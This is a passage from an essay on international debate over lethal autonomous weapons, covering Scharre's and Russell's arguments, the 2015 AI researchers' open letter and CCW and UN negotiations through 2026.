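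Scharre expected the earliest autonomous weapons to be loitering missiles, cyber weapons and submarine hunters. He expected militaries to start where there were few civilians, because robots on land could not easily tell fighters from civilians. That eases the humanitarian worry, but he thought that weapons under the sea, in space or in cyberspace could still be "quite troubling" for stability between states.

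He wanted people, according to Gubrud, to keep acting as moral agents and as a "human fuse" that cuts the machine off when something goes wrong. The *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Way Ahead* (2015), which Scharre's think tank, CNAS, made at the end of the week, added that the laws of war bind people, not machines. On this view, delegates should ask whether a commander can use the robot lawfully rather than whether the robot can judge proportionality. This is a sound legal point, but the commander must then foresee at launch what the robot will encounter later.

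A year later CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) spelled out what the commander needs:

- enough information about the weapon, the targets and the situation;
- enough time to make an informed decision that the attacks are lawful;
- the ability to determine when the weapon is no longer appropriate and the attacks should stop.

The statement required limits on autonomy to keep a failure from becoming a catastrophe, but it did not require constant supervision, which cruise missiles already operate without.

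### From a flash crash to a "flash war"

On 6 May 2010 the American stock market lost nearly 10% of its value in a few minutes. Scharre told the delegates that an automated trade had interacted with high-frequency trading algorithms too fast for anyone to step in. He thought that rival autonomous weapons might interact in the same way during a crisis. Like Sharkey, he expected countries to keep their algorithms secret from one another. Hackers, false data, human error or a malfunction could make things worse.

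CNAS's *When ‘Killer Robots’ Declare War* (2015) gives another example, a textbook on fly genetics whose price on Amazon passed $23.6 million in 2011. Simple rules can produce this result. Suppose one seller's program always charges 1% less than a rival, and the rival's always charges 30% more than the first. Neither rule is absurd, but together they raise the price by about 29% a round, so a $100 book passes $23.6 million after about fifty rounds. Two patrol drones programmed to answer each hostile move slightly more forcefully could escalate in the same way while following their instructions perfectly.

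Markets are an imperfect comparison. Gubrud noted that shares recovered most of their losses after the crash, whereas countries could not undo a war, especially one between nuclear powers. India asked a related question at the meeting about how states would end a conflict fought with such weapons: "when do you stop?"

Scharre proposed that states discuss "rules of the road" for autonomy in weapons. He had used a similar phrase in 2014, as Wareham noted, when he called for rules on appropriate use. By 2015 his aim was more specific, to keep weapons from interacting in ways their owners did not intend. Gubrud's summary also mentions "firebreaks", but in his talk Scharre left governments to work out what the rules would contain. They would face a trade-off, because preventing dangerous interactions may require states to reveal how their weapons behave, which they want to keep secret.

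### Scharre's objection to a ban

CNAS said in 2016 that arguments for bans "based on the state of technology today make little sense". The sensors that help a self-driving car avoid pedestrians might one day help a weapon avoid civilians. Scharre could later cite progress in recognition to support this view. According to Digital Watch, he recalled at a 2018 side event that technical experts in 2014 had not expected machines to be good at recognising targets, and said that this was now possible.

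The 2015 closing statement even used what appears to be Russell's evidence to argue against a ban. It cited "a leading researcher in artificial intelligence" on computers that could recognise over a thousand categories of object, and raised the possibility that they might learn to tell a person with a rifle from one with a rake. Russell gave a partial answer in 2023, when he described how researchers had put barely visible markings on a plastic turtle and recognition software took it for a rifle. A program that does well on ordinary pictures may still do badly against an enemy trying to fool it.

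If an argument for a ban depends on machines being inaccurate, Scharre's objection weakens it. The objection does not affect Russell's argument, which gets stronger as the machines improve.

### Prohibition or negotiated limits

| | Russell | Scharre |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | People use working weapons to kill on a mass scale | Weapons fail or interact, and a conflict escalates |
| Weapons of most concern | Small, cheap ones that target people | Fast systems belonging to rival states, including at sea and in cyberspace |
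| Remedy | A ban that prevents mass production | Agreed rules, human judgment and limits on autonomy |

Each remedy addresses only one of the two dangers. States that fear an accidental war have good reason to follow rules of the road, but a group planning a massacre does not. A ban on small anti-personnel weapons would leave submarine hunters and automated air defences in place. Russell recognised this in 2023, when he said that different arguments applied to submarines and fighter aircraft. Governments could adopt both measures, but deciding which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate is harder.

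Gubrud objected to starting with rules. Speaking for ICRAC, he asked whether talks on them would be "an effort to legalize killer robots as much as make them safe". He thought that Scharre was genuinely concerned about escalation but was also weakening calls for a treaty. Gubrud's article records no answer from Scharre. Gubrud did write that if rival states deployed networks of armed machines against each other, he would want them to talk, even if he doubted that they would succeed in time. In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts* (2017), Scharre warned against a "headlong rush" into autonomy, but also said that giving up the technology could mean losing uses that make war more humane.

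Gubrud's objection to discussing rules for using the weapons is strongest before anyone has fielded them, because such rules imply that states may have them. Once armies rely on the weapons, refusing to discuss rules does not protect anyone.

### What has happened since

Simple autonomous weapons came sooner than the 20 to 30 years the campaigners had estimated. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, called them "possible today", and Scharre said the same in 2017 about simple missions. Yet that same year, Russia's ambassador told Russell that the weapons he described could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

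Also in 2017, a Turkish manufacturer unveiled a drone called the Kargu. The company advertised that it could hit human targets autonomously using face recognition, in advertisements that Russell later retrieved from an internet archive. At a CCW meeting in May 2023, Turkey's ambassador denied that the drone had ever been autonomous or that anyone had claimed it was. The advertisements prove that the company made the claim, but not that the drone could do it. A 2021 UN report describes the drone's use in Libya in 2020, where retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged". Russell counts this as an autonomous attack, but the words he quotes could also describe an attack by a piloted drone.

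The war in Ukraine provides much more evidence about numbers. *KI am Schlachtfeld* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that both armies use drones in large numbers and increasingly fly them with the help of AI. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). The figure comes from one side in the war and covers all drones, including those that people steer all the way to the target.

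It is harder to establish how autonomous they are. Vasyl Martyshchenko's report on Ukrainian forces for Radio Svoboda has a headline that translates as "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator". But the soldier it quotes describes software that spots a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a square on the screen, which sounds like help for a pilot. The Ukrainian agency UNN reports in *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (2026) that AI helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. If a person picks the target and the software only steers the last stretch, the drone resembles Scharre's homing missile rather than an autonomous weapon, though an observer on the ground may be unable to tell the difference.

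Jamming is pushing armies toward more autonomous weapons, as Scharre predicted. In *It Is Already Impossible to Stop Development* (2026), the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua reports growing use of AI-equipped drones and explains why jamming may be becoming less effective against them. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting".

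The war in Ukraine thus matches part of Russell's forecast. Armies use drones on a vast scale and are giving them more autonomy, but this is not yet one person launching thousands that each find their own victims. His £6 price was a guess about future mass production. He expected autonomous weapons to spread among armed groups like AK-47s, of which roughly 100 million are in non-government hands. The precedent he gave the Lords was the Islamic State's converted civilian drones, but those had human pilots.

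The war is a poor test of Scharre's "flash war", because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting when these drones arrived. He feared a clash that neither government wanted, which is more likely where rival machines patrol a tense border or a stretch of sea in peacetime.

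## The July 2015 open letter and its use in Geneva

At the April 2015 meeting, ICRAC asked Stuart Russell what position the AI community took on autonomous weapons, and he answered that it was still forming one. On 28 July, he and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced an open letter calling for a ban. They announced it in Buenos Aires at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main gatherings. Tegmark (2015) recounts in *Open letter on AI weapons* that the Future of Life Institute helped to organise the letter. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had co-founded the institute a year earlier to reduce large-scale risks from new technology.

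### What the signatories wanted to ban

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) is four paragraphs long. It defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention" and gives one example, an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. It excludes cruise missiles, as well as drones if humans make all the targeting decisions. The signatories thought such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", an estimate much closer to that of Russell's colleagues in robotics than to that of the campaigners who had spoken of 20 or 30 years.

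The open letter calls for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The ban would cover only weapons that meet both conditions. Limiting it to offensive weapons would let navies keep the guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and Russell told Communications of the ACM (2015), a computing society's magazine, that nobody was discussing a treaty against anti-missile missiles because "they don't kill anyone". But "offensive" is a poor substitute for "aimed at people". Read literally, the letter would allow a sentry gun that shoots anyone who crosses a border, because the gun's purpose is defensive. It might also prohibit a drone that hunts unmanned submarines, which is offensive but may kill nobody.

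The letter does not define "meaningful human control" either, a phrase Article 36 had brought to Geneva. Walsh said the vagueness was deliberate, because it left room for bargaining at the end of any negotiation, when diplomats would take "a very pragmatic view" of what autonomous meant. He also admitted that "fire and forget" missiles sound a lot like autonomy. Leaving the terms open made it easier for thousands of people to sign, but it also left the definition to governments. Britain's definition was already so narrow that it covered hardly anything an army might soon buy.

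### The argument about an arms race

The signatories mention Arkin's side of the debate only briefly. They write that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties for the owner but makes it easier to go to war. The key question, in their view, is whether to start an arms race in AI weapons or prevent one. If any major military power pushes ahead, they expect the others to follow. The weapons need no rare or expensive materials, so all significant powers could mass-produce them cheaply, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The weapons would then reach the black market, and later terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories consider them ideal for tasks such as assassination and the selective killing of an ethnic group.

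The letter condenses Russell's argument about scale for people who had not heard him in Geneva. Its inference that cheap weapons would become widespread is plausible, but it gives no argument for its claim that one power's progress makes a race "virtually inevitable". If that claim is true, a ban would be difficult to achieve, since it would have to bind every major power to work. The cheap materials that make these weapons easy to spread also make them hard to suppress.

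The signatories had different fears. Mark Gubrud, who had signed, told Communications of the ACM that the danger came from the great powers and dismissed the idea of small actors with superweapons as "James Bond cartoon fantasies". He expected autonomy to increase a military's strength only modestly, not enough for North Korea to defeat the United States. Someone who agreed with Gubrud could sign the letter because of its warning about an arms race without accepting its warning about warlords.

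The letter also says that AI can make battlefields safer without creating new tools for killing. Researchers gave the magazine examples such as robots that clear mines and software that translates between soldiers and civilians. Walsh added target identification, with a human still deciding whether to fire. He said it could help prevent another mistake like that of the USS Vincennes, which Arkin had cited in favour of autonomous weapons. The incident supports Walsh's proposal at least as well, because the crew needed a better reading of the radar track rather than a machine to fire for them.

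### Chemists, biologists and physicists

The signatories write that most AI researchers, like most chemists and biologists, do not want to turn their work into weapons. These researchers also do not want others to "tarnish their field" by building AI weapons and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits. The signatories add that chemists and biologists supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and that most physicists supported the bans on nuclear weapons in space and on blinding lasers.

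The comparison with chemists shows that a profession can support a ban on weapons made from its own science without giving up the science. It is weaker as a forecast. Chemists did build poison gas in the First World War, and the profession's present attitude comes partly from the horror that followed and from the treaties themselves. Nerve agents also have little civilian use, whereas the software that lets a drone follow a cyclist for a film crew could let it follow a soldier.

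Signing the letter did not commit anyone to refuse military work. Russell said it could be "morally consistent" to argue for a ban while developing AI weapons, for instance to defend one's country against an unprovoked attack by an enemy using them. In July 2018, the Future of Life Institute organised a separate pledge in which people and companies promised not to help build lethal autonomous weapons.

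### Who signed

| Date | AI and robotics researchers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2015 | more than 1,500 | not given |
| 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 | over 11,000 |
| Undated, after the launch | 2,981 | 17,190 |
| 15 January 2016 | 3,037 | more than 17,000 |

The first figure is from Communications of the ACM and the second from Tegmark. The third is from a copy of the letter that the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2015) circulated with a list of notable signatories, and the last is from an update to the campaign's *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). That article opens by saying that more than 3,000 researchers "and related professionals" had signed a letter released on 28 July. This does not fit Tegmark's count a day later unless the campaign revised the sentence afterwards. By May 2026 the institute's page showed a total of 34,378 signatures, without a separate count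 for researchers.

Most of the researchers who signed the letter did so within six months. The other signatories outnumbered them by more than five to one, and the press concentrated on a few of these, such as Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Steve Wozniak. Communications of the ACM counted Musk and Hawking among the letter's 1,500 "researchers". The less famous signatories are better evidence of opinion in the field. They included fourteen current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations, as well as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and 21 of his staff. Russell could no longer have told ICRAC that the community had no position, although the letter did not show what non-signatories believed.

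The letter mentions neither the UN nor the CCW and has no addressee, although Communications of the ACM also reported that it urged the UN to support a ban. The magazine was describing the organisers' hopes, since Walsh told it that the letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along".

### Objections to the letter and to a ban

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale who testified at the April 2016 meeting, has long favoured a ban but also raises objections to one. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017), he argues that lethal autonomy is "a feature set" that engineers can add to almost any weapon, rather than a weapon itself, so it is unclear what a treaty would prohibit. He imagines a walking robot loaded with explosives and sent by satellite navigation to a military outpost, which becomes a makeshift hospital while the robot is on its way. The robot is not intelligent, but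 it will kill the patients unless someone checks the site before it explodes. If a treaty required that check, states would ask why it did not also cover cruise missiles, which the open letter explicitly leaves out.

He proposes putting off the definition. States would first agree on the principle that only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions about humans. They would then ban the cases that nearly everyone rejects, such as autonomous weapons that can launch nuclear warheads, and use those cases to campaign for a broad ban with exceptions. Missile defences would be exempt from the start, and any state seeking another exception would have to show that it could control the weapon and that someone would be accountable for it. This plan is more workable than the letter's single sentence, but states would need a definition as soon as one of them disputed whether its weapon required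 an exception.

Verification is harder because the difference between a lethal and a non-lethal robot may be a switch or a few lines of code, which a government could remove before an inspection and restore afterwards. Walsh cited the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent and said that no arms company sold them after it. That treaty has no inspectors and relies on organisations such as the Red Cross to expose violations. Wallach points out that blinding lasers were fairly easy to define and that their use is easy to prove afterwards, whereas those who use autonomous killing features will probably hide it. The dispute over whether the Kargu attacked on its own in Libya supports his point. Russell's proposals to watch for mass production and to separate the firing circuit from the computer would help with factories and new designs, but they would not establish who or what selected a particular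 target.

A simpler objection is that signatures record opinions and prove nothing about weapons, but its force depends on the claim. The signatures are direct evidence of whether AI researchers want to build such weapons, though only for those who chose to sign. The signatories had built many of the components, so their opinion on whether the weapons were feasible within years deserved consideration. They had no special knowledge of how rival governments behave, which is the basis for predicting an arms race. Wallach thought the wider public consensus for a ban came partly from science fiction, though he was inclined to respect the intuition behind it.

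His own testimony relied on engineering arguments. Complex systems sometimes behave in ways their designers did not foresee, even when nobody makes a mistake, and tests cannot cover every situation. Each repair or new feature can change the behaviour and require more testing. A system that keeps learning on the battlefield would need constant retesting, which he called impossible. He also told delegates to consider what a weapon carries along with its chance of failure, since the same small chance is far worse with a nuclear missile than with a machine gun. That gives governments a reason to ban some autonomous weapons even if they doubt the letter's forecast.

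### What governments did with the letter and the testimony

The campaign immediately turned its attention to 13 November 2015, when the CCW's members would decide whether to continue the talks. The members agreed to continue and slightly widened the mandate. They had also renewed the talks in 2014, before the letter existed, so the letter may not have been the reason. In April 2016, Walsh presented the researchers' case in Geneva at a side event during the third meeting. Side events are open to delegates but are not part of the official proceedings.

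China's references to Hawking and Russell do not show that the letter influenced its position. Its delegation cited both men in April 2015, three months before the letter's release. It mentioned Hawking again in 2016, but in connection with human extinction, which the letter does not discuss.

The April 2016 meeting recommended a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all members, and the treaty's review conference set one up that December. By then, according to Wallach, 19 states had called for a pre-emptive ban. He also writes that the large military powers, notably the United States, had said publicly that they would support a ban if the members wanted one, but had made their reluctance clear in private. Because the United States can block a ban in this forum, its promise committed it to little.

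In a 2018 working paper for the new group, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the United States argued that autonomy could help protect civilians. Its examples included munitions that deactivate themselves, better awareness of where civilians are, and machines that reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence. The last is Arkin's argument about the robot at the checkpoint. Israel also argued that more precise targeting could reduce harm to civilians. Arkin, however, had combined his case with a call for a moratorium and wanted the benefits demonstrated before anyone used the weapons. Governments that wanted to keep their options open could cite the benefits he hoped for without accepting those conditions.

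### The company founders' letter and *Slaughterbots*

Walsh released a second letter at IJCAI in Melbourne on 21 August 2017. The new group had been due to meet for the first time that day, but the UN had cancelled the session because some states had not paid their contributions. The signatories were 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries, including Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. They addressed the CCW by name, whereas the 2015 letter had demanded a ban without addressing any particular body. They warned of wars fought faster than people can comprehend, a concern closer to Scharre's than anything in the 2015 text, and implored the CCW's members to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", without specifying what kind of protection they wanted. The letter never uses the word "ban", although newspapers reported it as a call for one.

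The group finally met in November 2017. During the session, campaigners showed *Slaughterbots*, a short film Russell had made with the Future of Life Institute. In the film, a salesman demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. Russia's ambassador dismissed such weapons as decades away.

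Scharre objected more substantially a month later, in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*. He accepted that someone could build a small drone of this kind, but disputed the film's assumptions that governments would mass-produce them as weapons of mass destruction, that terrorists would obtain large numbers of them and that nobody would develop a defence. Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues published a reply in January 2018. The film vividly shows what one drone could do to one person, which was the least disputed part of Russell's case, but it could not show how likely the rest was.

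### The 2019 compromise

Russell, Scharre and Arkin then wrote *Autonomous Weapon Systems: A Roadmapping Exercise* (2019) with Walsh and three other AI researchers. The paper proposed a temporary moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people, with possible exceptions. It also called for principles on human involvement in the use of force, measures against accidental escalation, steps to keep the weapons from criminals and terrorists, and research into reducing harm to civilians.

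The proposal reflected the views of all three. Arkin had asked for a moratorium in 2014, Russell worried most about weapons that hunt people, and Scharre had wanted rules to stop machines from dragging states into war. Replacing "offensive" with "anti-personnel" resolved the 2015 letter's worst ambiguity, since the proposal now covered the sentry gun but not the submarine hunter. However, it gave up a permanent ban, so a state could sign up while expecting to field the weapons later, which is what ICRAC and the campaign feared.

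The paper appeared in September, after the governmental experts finished their sessions for the year. In November 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles from the experts' own discussions. The principles affirm that the laws of war apply and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but they include no ban or moratorium.

### The negotiations since 2023

In November 2023, the group of experts received a more ambitious task, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the kind of instrument (official report of the 2024 decisions, reprinted in United Nations, 2025). Its Dutch chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (transcript in United Nations, 2026).

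The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The treaty has 128 parties, so this means that none of them blocked the text, not that all of them support a ban. Stop Killer Robots (2026) gave a better measure of support in August, when it counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Of these, 66 were parties to the treaty, just over half the membership.

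Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a great military power, proposed that the review conference in November 2026 open negotiations. Magnus Løvold of the pro-treaty group Lex International followed how the proposal changed in closed talks. The table is based on his account, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

| Stage | Proposed task |
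|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

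"Elaborate" commits states to work on a text but not to produce a treaty, and they must still work by consensus. Løvold's headline blames Russia and the United States equally, but his account of the last night is mostly about Russia, whose delegates reportedly said that they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. He describes the Americans as helping to weaken the text earlier. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that advocacy groups blame Russia for most of the obstruction. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Tegmark, eleven years after he helped to launch the letter, complained that states had agreed "it is sufficient to just talk about the issue".

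The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has been much more willing to act, though its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. It adopted one in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions and Russia, Belarus and North Korea against, according to the United Nations press service. The vote on the next one, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The latest resolution had the support of 163 states in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

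The 2025 resolution expresses several of the researchers' worries. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes a passage in which governments express concern about an "emerging arms race", a lower threshold for conflict, escalation, and the spread of the weapons to non-state actors. The open letter includes all of these except escalation, which was Scharre's subject. Heyns and the campaign had raised some of them before 2015, so the wording shows that the concerns became common among governments but doesn't show that the letter was the cause.

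Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. One precedent is the Ottawa Treaty on landmines, which a group of governments negotiated on their own after the CCW failed to ban the weapons in the 1990s. By the time Wallach wrote, 162 countries had committed to it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could attract most of the General Assembly's majority, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out, and by the letter's reasoning, one major power that pushes ahead is enough to start the arms race.
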